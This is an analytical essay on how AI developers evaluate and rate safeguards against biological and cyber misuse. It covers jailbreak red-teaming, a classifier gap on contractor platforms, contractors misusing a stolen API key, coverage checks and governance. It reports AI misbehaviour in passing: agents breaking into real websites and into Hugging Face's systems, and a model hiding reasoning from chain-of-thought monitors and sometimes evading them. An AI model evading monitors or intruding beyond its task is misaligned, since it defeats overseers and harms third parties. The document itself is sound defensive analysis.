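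A later design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), went through more than 1,700 hours of human red-teaming. Testers found no universal jailbreak that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all the target questions, and they found weaknesses more slowly than in any other system in the comparison. The bound on repeated failed thefts applies here too, but only to attempts like those the testers made.

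### Automated testers against the bug bounty

Anthropic closed its goal for internal red-teaming with a comparison that suggests human testers had been missing a lot. It gave its automated system the same eight questions as the bug bounties of 20 April to 11 September, against the same three generations of biology classifiers. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

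This helps defenders, since a company can run such a system before every release and fix the weaknesses it finds. It also makes a bug bounty with no serious reports weaker evidence than it used to be. If the best human submission on every question could have been improved, the lack of serious reports may reflect the participants' limits rather than the strength of the safeguards.

It also weakens one of Anthropic's arguments from 2025. The company thought attackers were unlikely to find a universal jailbreak and keep it to themselves, because they would have to find it well before everyone else who was looking, including bounty hunters. A private attacker with a comparable automated system might find one that early. Anthropic can reply that it will usually have the stronger system and the first chance to use it. But in February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that generates universal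 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so developers are not the only ones with this ability.

The published result shows that the system beat the humans, but not how well the classifiers resisted either. Testing eight questions against three related classifiers does not amount to 24 independent trials, and the update does not include how much dangerous detail the winning attacks obtained. Anthropic plans a longer post.

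### Effort needed on successive models

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the time its red-teamers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. In one comparison of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, experts needed 40 times as much time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer system.

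That improvement covers a narrow area. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on the biological requests its developer had chosen to defend against, but only about ten minutes on other harmful requests. He attributed the gains to companies' efforts rather than to the models becoming more capable. A new model may therefore be more dangerous but no better protected, so developers have to test each new model's safeguards.

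AISI's published comparison covers systems that are now more than a year old. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested newer ones and estimated what jailbreaking them would cost an attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while two other companies' models cost much less to jailbreak. Estimates in dollars can be compared with the assumed attacker's budget. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case may have up to $30,000, so FAR.AI's result does not rule out that such a person could pay for a jailbreak, though a weapon project would have other expenses.

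The skill of the search matters as well as its cost. In the full study, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a search guided by experts found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models as a random search did. The study also supports Davies's point about narrow gains. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had as many or more in the four other fields.

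Results like these are hard to combine because testers define "universal jailbreak" differently. Anthropic's first study required detailed answers to ten questions, Clymer and colleagues require answers as good as unrestricted access would give, and AISI counts an attack that makes the model comply at a high rate. Anthropic has drafted a scale that rates cybersecurity jailbreaks by degree, based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could discover it. The score can fall without any change in the safeguards, because a jailbreak that finds a flaw adds nothing once ordinary scanners can find the same flaw.

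The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, has released the first version of a common framework for cybersecurity jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. For biology, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. GovAI recommends that developers report how easily people can get past the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

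### How testers differ from attackers

Some features of these tests make the safeguards look weaker than they are. In the public challenge, an automatic grader told participants whether their answers were good enough, and on one question every successful tester needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. A novice making a weapon has no grader and may not notice that an answer is wrong. Red-teamers are also usually more skilled than novices. Clymer and colleagues prefer this because it makes the estimate err on the side of caution, and they suggest hiring people for their technical record, paying them well for success and making sure they own no shares in the company.

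Other features of red-teaming make safeguards look stronger than they are. Red-teamers have to obey the law, as do the people whom companies hire to test weight security, so experts use their judgement to adjust for the illegal shortcuts an attacker could take. Red-teamers also stop when the contract or the prize ends, while an attacker can wait for a better jailbreak to appear. And they test only the system that the company gives them. For instance, they could not have found that Anthropic's classifiers were off for some contractor traffic unless they had been allowed to test that route.

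Outside testing can still lead to large improvements. Red-teamers at AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's defences. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness instead of patching only that one. This is a strong response to a single finding, but like any repair, it makes the earlier test results less relevant.

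### Monitoring, bans and real misuse

There is least evidence about safeguards outside the model. GovAI notes that current evaluations largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run its slower classifiers on the bug bounty traffic to see how well they detected people who were getting past the fast ones. This would produce a detection rate, which a developer needs to estimate how much bans slow an attacker down, but Anthropic's report did not include one.

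Real cases provide a little evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse. WDBO reports that some of the people involved tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. Although the novice attacker in safety cases may be hypothetical, these cases show that real people test the biology safeguards and that Anthropic's monitoring caught at least some of them.

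Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases, because Anthropic chose them for being notable or new and cannot count the ones it missed. It also reports that only one, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Those models have stronger safeguards, which may have kept attackers away. But Fable 5 was also new, and Anthropic released it with nearly all biology blocked, so there was little for a biological attacker to exploit.

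### The cost to legitimate users

A developer can make a classifier harder to defeat by having it block more, but it will then block more legitimate requests too. When a biology request triggers the classifier, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic knew at launch that this would frustrate biologists. It defends the decision by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Its August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed on by about 85%.

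Attackers' success rates mean little without the rate at which safeguards block harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass any red-team test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports both rates, and the later design improved on both. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. That average understates the effect on people who ask about biology, since most traffic has nothing to do with it. In Anthropic's rapid-repair experiment, retraining the classifier raised the share of harmless advanced biology questions it blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more examples of harmless biology to the training data could probably undo the increase, but a company that repairs its classifiers every few days may not have time to do so.

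Virologists, toxicologists and drug developers still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work. Anthropic says it is committed to giving them access through vetting, and GovAI recommends trusted access for researchers, with extra oversight to make up for the looser restrictions. As more scientists get such access, preventing misuse of it will depend on vetting and monitoring instead of the classifiers. Developers have tested the classifiers for thousands of hours but have published far fewer results on vetting and monitoring.

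## Checking that safeguards cover every access route and stay switched on

Red-teamers attack the system a developer gives them, so even a perfect result applies only to that system. A model has many access routes, including the public app, the programming interface, contractors' tools, internal tools and early versions that partners test. A classifier that resists attack in the app gives no protection on a route where it isn't running. A company-wide rating therefore depends on both how well each safeguard works and whether it was running on every route throughout the period under review.

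Auditors have long treated these questions separately. A Type 2 report, like the SOC 2 one that Anthropic holds, covers how controls worked over a whole period. For example, the cybersecurity company HUMAN Security states in its *HUMAN Type 2 SOC 3 Final Report* that it evaluated its controls "throughout the period August 1, 2023 to July 31, 2024". If a control had been switched off for one day in those twelve months, that would count against the claim, even though a description of the control would still be accurate.

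### Eleven months without classifiers

Developers train their models on human feedback from contractors, who talk to a model or compare its answers. Outside vendors vetted Anthropic's contractors. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any of the traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with those safeguards, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

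The cause was a flag, a label that tells a system how to treat a request. Anthropic intended this one only for internal use, but the contractors' traffic carried it too. The flag switched off both the classifiers' blocking and the logging, so the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Anthropic's slower checks, which are meant to catch what the real-time classifiers miss, were therefore disabled along with them. RAND's benchmarks for weight security count independent layers of defence, but these two layers depended on the same setting.

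The vetting was also weak. In February, Anthropic had said its safeguards included manually vetting users who were exempt from the classifiers. The contractors were exempt in practice, but many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", people with basic technical training whom the classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic adds in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

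The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic found the gap. The gap closed in April 2026, the same month an outside tip alerted the company to a different problem on the same platforms, so one investigation may have led to the other, though this is a guess. How Anthropic found the gap matters for later ratings, because the company may have no way of finding the next one if it found this one by luck rather than through a routine test.

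### What the rescan could establish

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and the remaining 62 came from neither.

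Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or harmful research. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against misuse by a single careful attacker, who would have tried to look like a contractor doing the job. Anthropic itself said a red-teaming job was a likely way in, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If they found nothing clearly concerning in those 30, as many as 34 of the 378 could still have been concerning, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have settled the matter with fairly little effort.

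The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate this by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many the model flagged. Without that estimate, a small number of flagged transcripts could mean that there was little misuse or that the scan missed much of it.

The argument from short conversations fits Anthropic's view that non-experts would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, but one person can hold many short conversations. Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that so many answers are needed, since someone stuck on one problem might get substantial help from a single exchange. For a contractor who wanted prolonged help, the gap was more useful than a jailbreak. Anthropic expected publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in five to ten, whereas the contractors' route was open every day for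 eleven months.

### The February rating and its correction

When Anthropic issued its first Risk Report in February 2026, the gap had existed for nine months. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "Very low but not negligible" and gave the classifiers as its first reason. Its analysis of the models under ASL-3 concentrated on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a classifier that is running. Anthropic now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so it left out the contractors' route altogether. An outside reviewer might have asked about that route, but METR reviewed only the section on automated research.

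The system card for Mythos Preview repeated the February verdict. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that card, the verdict relied partly on access controls for people exempt from the classifiers.

In August, Anthropic changed its assessment of the February risk to "low". It made this change because the discovery of the gap suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", even though it thinks the gap probably did no harm. Mowshowitz summarises the current biological rating as low, but not negligible.

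That reasoning is sound, since the length of the gap shows how slowly Anthropic can notice this kind of mistake. Suppose a company accidentally opens one such gap a year. If it takes eleven months to notice each one, an average of 0.9 gaps are open at any moment, and an outsider should assume that one is probably open today. If it takes a week, the average is about 0.02. Mowshowitz similarly says that if someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route without any.

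It is harder to say whether "low" is enough of a correction. Neither phrase has a number attached, so nobody can check whether moving up one step matches what Anthropic learned. Mowshowitz accepts the rating as reasonable for now.

### The contractors who reached Mythos Preview

The tip that Anthropic received in April 2026 was about a few contractors at data-labelling vendors. They had exploited a flaw in the human feedback platforms to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, and for roughly two of those weeks they could use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the classifiers that block biological content.

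The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the access route the same day. The contractors did not reach the weights, customer data or the company's core networks. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. He agrees that the contractors are unlikely to have worked on biological weapons, and would worry far more that they had collected the model's answers to train another model to copy its abilities.

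A 90-minute response is impressive, but an attacker also benefits from the time before it. Here that was several weeks, and it ended only because an outsider spoke up. The 30-day limit for corrective action in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan also leaves out the time before discovery, because it starts when the company learns of a serious change.

The incident was also more serious than the small number of people suggests, because of the model involved. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview could give "specific, actionable information" that might save even experts substantial time, and it had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. Two weeks is short compared with the projects Anthropic worries about, but the contractors might have kept their access much longer without the tip. Anthropic had logs to check, which it lacked for the classifier gap, so its conclusion about these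 few people rests on firmer evidence.

### How a small gap can dominate the total

A calculation with invented numbers shows why coverage matters so much. Let *g* be the share of harmful attempts that go through an unprotected route, and *b* the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards on the other routes. If every attempt on the unprotected route succeeds, then

total success rate = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *b*.

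Suppose the safeguards fail against 2% of attempts where they are running, and 1% of attempts use the unprotected route. The overall failure rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%, and about a third of those failures come through the unprotected route.

| Attempts through the gap | Total success, 2% bypass elsewhere | Share of successes due to the gap | Total success if the developer halves the bypass rate |
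|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 34% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 72% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 21.6% | 93% | 20.8% |

When 1% of attempts use the gap, closing it helps as much as halving the bypass rate everywhere else, which might take months of work on the classifiers. If 20% of attackers find the gap, the total success rate is about 22%, and better classifiers barely lower it. Red-teamers who tested only the protected routes would report a 2% success rate in every row.

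The risk from a gap in safeguards depends on the share of attackers who use it, which can differ greatly from the route's share of ordinary traffic. A contractor platform might carry a tiny fraction of a company's traffic but attract a large fraction of the people trying to get around the company's safeguards, especially if they tell one another about it. A developer that weighted its routes by traffic would then underestimate the risk.

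The formula probably overstates the success of attempts through the gap, because a model without classifiers still has its trained refusals. If refusals stopped half of those attempts, the 22% would fall to about 12%. An attacker would also have had to get a job with a vendor first, which takes time and leaves a name on file.

### Four checks for coverage

A developer should begin with a list of every access route. The February report shows the danger of compiling it from memory, because people leave out routes they don't think of as products. A better starting point is the servers that run the model, since every request has to reach them. The developer can compare the number of requests the servers answered with the number the classifiers examined. If the servers answered 100 million and the classifiers examined 98 million, somebody has to account for the other two million. Comparing the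 totals doesn't require reading anyone's conversations, so it raises few privacy problems. It would also have exposed the contractor gap even with the logging off, as long as the servers kept a count.

A list can still be wrong, so the developer should also sample live traffic on each route and check that the classifier ran. Anthropic already samples its own staff's use of AI agents to look for misbehaviour by the models. According to Mowshowitz, it samples a quarter of some kinds of agent traffic, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and 0.02% of all traffic, though it doesn't apply the last rate consistently. Even the lowest rate would be more than enough to check coverage, since a 0.02% sample of the contractors' 133 million exchanges would contain about 26,600, all without a classifier result. But the sample has to come from the servers themselves, because the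 flag had kept the contractors' traffic out of the usual records.

Mowshowitz objects that the agent monitoring skips any step in which the model uses no tools. He would rather give every output some chance of random review, however harmless it looks. The same rule makes sense for access routes, because a failure can go unnoticed on a route that a developer exempts as low-risk.

Sampling shows whether a classifier ran, but a classifier can run without blocking anything. To catch failures like this that raise no alarm, the developer can send standard forbidden requests through each access route every day. It should check that the system blocked each request, that the log recorded it and that a reviewer received the alert. A failure at any of these points should trigger an alarm.

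Controls have often failed unnoticed at Anthropic. The company found that its filters for removing certain misleading transcripts from training data had not worked for several generations of models. Mowshowitz also points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only during a large review of past records, prompted by events at OpenAI. These failures involved different controls from the biological classifiers, but they support Anthropic's suspicion that there are other gaps.

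Finally, the developer should log every exemption, including who approved it, the reason, the users it covers and an expiry date. If someone had needed to renew the internal-use flag every three months, they would have had several chances to ask why 50,000 outsiders were using it. Blocking and logging should also have separate off switches, because exempt users have fewer safeguards than anyone else and the developer needs better records of their conversations.

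Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It has also asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. It is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The update is mainly about incidents in cybersecurity tests, but an accidental setting also caused the contractor gap, so similar controls would help there.

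Any of the four checks could have missed the contractors with the API key. A list of intended routes would not include one created by exploiting a flaw, and the contractors' traffic may have looked normal in a sample. To catch them, a developer would have to compare how each key is used with the work its holder is supposed to do.

### When to rate again

Any of these checks can turn up something that makes a published rating out of date, and so can events outside the company. The table lists four kinds of event that should reopen a rating and what Anthropic has committed to publish about each. The policy entries for the last three come from the row on known weapons in Anthropic's July 2026 policy.

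| Event | When it should reopen the rating | Anthropic's practice or promise |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Before release, or before wide internal use, if it is more capable than the models already rated | A system card with each release. Risk Reports must cover an internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models |
| New access route | Before the route opens, unless tests show that the existing safeguards run on it | Routes are not among the items in the row |
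| Failed control | As soon as the company knows how long the failure lasted and how many people it affected | A promise to keep protections at least as robust over time and to "publish updates in our Risk Reports" |
| New jailbreak | When it is universal and the company cannot fix it within the time that the rating assumed | Continual assessment through red-teaming, bounties and threat intelligence, with no promise to publish each finding |

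Of Anthropic's promises, the one to publish updates best fits the classifier gap, and Anthropic kept it. But Risk Reports come out only every three to six months. Anthropic corrected the February rating about four months after the gap closed. If a control failed just after one report, the public might not learn of it until the next.

A developer has some good reasons to wait before disclosing a gap in its safeguards. Announcing the gap before closing it would help attackers, and Anthropic needed time to scan 133 million exchanges before it could say what had happened. Readers would also soon stop paying attention if a developer issued a new rating for every minor jailbreak. But once a company has closed a serious gap, it can still publish a short note with the dates, the number of people affected and a warning that the current rating is under review.

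Anthropic can also publish updates between reports, as it did when it explained its August change to Fable 5's biology classifier on its website. A deliberate change like that should also prompt a review of the rating if it lets through noticeably more dangerous material. System cards can include changed ratings too. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 repeated that Anthropic now considered the risk from misaligned models low rather than very low. System cards are less reliable for catching errors, though, since the Mythos Preview card repeated the February verdict on biological weapons, including its mistake.

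A developer could state each rating's assumptions in advance, so that the decision to rate again depends less on its own judgement at an awkward moment. OpenAI's governance framework for the EU code similarly calls for the company to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reason for accepting a risk would no longer hold. In February, Anthropic could have written that its rating assumed classifiers on all traffic except from users it had vetted itself. The discovery in April would then have cancelled the rating at once.

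## Reaching a verdict and acting on a shortfall

How a developer words a verdict largely determines whether anyone can show that it is wrong. Developers may state that the safeguards meet a standard, describe the residual risk in a word, or argue from stated assumptions, and they often combine these approaches.

### What would prove a verdict wrong

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it claimed to meet a written standard. An outsider could disprove this claim by showing that a required measure was missing, or that an attacker the standard covers had got past the safeguards. A theft by an engineer with access to the weights would not have disproved it, because Anthropic had excluded such people from the standard. A company can therefore truthfully report that it meets its standard while a serious risk remains.

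A yes-or-no verdict is also hard to test if its standard is unclear. Unless OpenAI publishes how effective each safeguard must be, for example, an outsider can't tell which test results would count as a failure.

A word such as "very low" is harder still to disprove. Suppose a company uses it to mean a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, and the true figure is 10%. A year without a catastrophe has a 99% chance of happening if the company is right and a 90% chance if it is wrong, so one such year is almost no evidence either way. It would take about 32 of them to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. In practice, a company revises the word when it discovers that something it relied on was false, as Anthropic did with its February biological rating after it found the classifier gap.

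A broadly worded standard can cover risks that no list of measures mentions. It can also stop a company from using careless rivals to excuse its own risks. Anthropic has to assess the absolute risk left after its safeguards, and it promises to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models.

An argument is easiest to criticize when its assumptions are stated. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because novices would need weeks of continuous help, classifiers run on every route, and staff fix any universal jailbreak within a week. Finding a route without classifiers would break that argument, even if nobody had misused the route. The risk might still be low, but the company could no longer use that argument to show it. This approach is weakest when the argument depends on an assumption that nobody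 thought to write down.

The verdict also depends on who judges the argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. He would trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI even less to judge theirs. But he accepts that a government with a veto over releases could abuse that power, and he doesn't offer a solution.

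### Who decides

Who makes the judgment matters more when the evidence is unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that ruling out a model having reached one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. The policy doesn't explain what happens if they disagree. After deciding, they inform the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the Board.

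The procedure changes when the case for going ahead rests largely on low marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The Board and the trust must then both approve the report, and Anthropic must describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The wording of a rating can therefore affect who makes the decision. If the chief executive and the officer judge the absolute risk to be low, they can approve the report themselves without the marginal argument. If they judge the industry-wide risk to be high and want to go ahead because rivals would do so anyway, they need the consent of both bodies. An executive who expected the Board to object would have a reason to rate the risk "low".

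Anthropic's staff provide some protection against this. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and staff can raise suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including with an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff can challenge a verdict but can't block it.

At OpenAI, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The Board's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI announced in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), oversees major releases and leadership's decisions on those recommendations. At Google DeepMind, a governance body has to find the safety case adequate before a model goes on general release. These bodies rely mostly on their own companies' tests. In November 2026, Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies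 that develop the models.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, the final decision normally belongs to executives who are also responsible for the company's products. The cost of a delay, such as lost sales, is immediate and easy to count, while nobody can point to a catastrophe that a delay prevented. This imbalance can lead even a sincere executive to find ambiguous evidence reassuring. But a chief executive can stop work across a company faster than a committee can.

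Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require the Board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Mowshowitz would require approval from the Board, the trust, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for any substantial increase in capability, and would also give some technical staff a veto. These changes would make a delay more likely when the evidence is poor, but the Board would still depend on a report written by the company's own staff.

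People also disagree about whether a bad verdict should stop a release automatically. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, thinks it helps that a Risk Report can't block anything, because its writers have less reason to soften it. Mowshowitz agrees that this makes the reports more likely to be honest, but he considers the lack of a mandatory check before release the policy's most important omission. Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant releases. For most models, though, the policy doesn't specify a result that would require the officer to refuse.

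### Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic's pause pledge, which it dropped in February 2026, had an exception that changed between versions, according to Williams and Freund. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

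Before Version 3, Anthropic started with a high standard that it could lower if others were careless. Under Version 3, it starts with a lower standard and promises to raise it in certain situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Does Anthropic have to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or loses its lead |
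| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument | Match or exceed the competitors' protection | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close competitor has weaker safeguards | None specific to this situation | No |

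"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research, so neither commitment to delay would apply if a less capable model's safeguards against biological misuse fell short. In that case, Anthropic has promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report. Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't keep even these promises. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and its policy says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

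Williams and Freund defend the change by comparing Anthropic's options. If Anthropic had kept the old pledge and paused, it would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. If it had kept the pledge and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk, even when that was false. They think Anthropic did better to drop the pledge openly, explain why and publish more about the risks. They were also less troubled than other critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

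Mowshowitz thinks the situation in the last row of the table is the most likely one, and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead. He also worries that the company is no longer preparing to pause. Stopping a large training run or withdrawing a model takes planning, and a company that has not promised to do either may be unable to when it needs to.

The defence is strongest for protection that takes years to build, such as SL4, because no company could wait that long while its competitors continued. It is much weaker for a shortfall that a few weeks of work would fix. Anthropic could have promised delays of that length unconditionally, and Williams and Freund also think it could have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else.

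### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI faced this shorter kind of shortfall in August 2026. Shortly before, agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but evaluations of it soon raised a separate concern.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level | Paused internal work on Astra that missed its stricter security requirements |
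| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | The new requirements for that run were in place | Restarted the run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk | Announced limits on access to its strongest cyber functions |
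| 3 September | The same | Released Astra |

In its defence, OpenAI acted before it was sure. It published its concern the day after reaching it, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) stresses that the release was not automatic. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security work, and estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

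But it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the Critical threshold. In August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and Astra as reasons for slowing down, and in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. The episode is therefore better evidence that a serious accident can stop training than that a capability threshold can.

On a strict reading of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. It instead paused only the work that missed its new requirements. Arguing that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level would fit badly with its governance framework, in which OpenAI describes treating models as past a threshold, out of caution, when it couldn't rule this out. It could better argue that it listed stricter controls on the same day that it raised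 the concern. But it set out what the safeguards had to achieve for a Critical model only on 1 September, in the announcement that also declared Astra's safeguards sufficient, so outsiders could not question the standard before OpenAI applied it. OpenAI had also already written in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", the document by which it then judged Astra.

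The evidence for the verdict is also mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had ten such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. This calculation overstates the danger because it leaves out classifiers and monitoring, but it shows why a large improvement may still not be sufficient.

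OpenAI also relies on monitors to catch harmful actions that the model takes by itself, but these became less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI responds that Astra is less likely to misbehave in the first place. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI correctly warned in an addition to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, though this warning would have been more useful before the release.

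Because access is restricted, the verdict covers a particular version of the model for particular users. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. OpenAI first gave those functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This lets the company release most of the model's value before its safeguards are strong enough to give everyone full access. But the standard version can still do the dangerous tasks that it refuses, so the restriction depends on jailbreak resistance, vetting and security against theft of the weights. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

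OpenAI stopped some of its work for weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which suggests that a company can promise short delays on its own. The pause was partial and brief, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about falling behind.

### A one-page rating sheet

A developer could state its verdict, and what would change it, on one page. The middle column below shows an example for Heron, an invented model that may be able to help amateurs make known biological weapons. Heron's developer, also invented, has classifiers, red-teamers and five routes of access to the model. The right-hand column shows the same sheet without the evidence.

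| Heron, rated 1 December 2026 | With evidence | If the evidence were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help in making known biological weapons. Tests of 12 October could not rule it out, so the company treats Heron as past it | The same threshold. Nobody has tested Heron, so the company treats it as past it |
| Attacker | Misuse: small groups with basic training, $30,000 and six months. Theft: ten criminals with $1 million. Not covered: states, and staff with access to the weights | The same |
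| Access routes | Public app, programming interface, contractor platform, staff tools, outside testers. Server and classifier counts matched on all five in November | The same five, listed from memory. Nobody has compared the counts |
| Required level | Skilled testers need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and staff fix any they learn of within seven days. Weights: SL3 against criminals | The same |
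| Evidence | One universal jailbreak on 26 October, after 140 hours; fixed in four days. Another 600 hours of testing, 2–20 November, found none. Daily forbidden requests on each route, 1 September to 30 November: system blocked 453 of 455. One theft test, August to October, failed. Design review, September | Red-teaming of the previous model, March 2026. One theft test, February 2026, before the weights moved to a new data centre |
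| Known gaps | Classifier off for outside testers on 14 and 15 October; staff read all 310 requests. No measurement of how quickly monitoring catches misuse | Unknown, because nobody has looked |
| Confidence | Misuse: 85% that no universal jailbreak stays open for more than seven days before 1 March. Theft: 60% that a criminal group's next operation would fail, mostly because of the design review | No figure |
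| Decision | Adequate on four routes; release on 8 December. Outside testers wait until their route has passed 30 daily checks. Second theft test by 28 February | Not shown to be adequate. No release. Staff use on one logged route with classifiers on |
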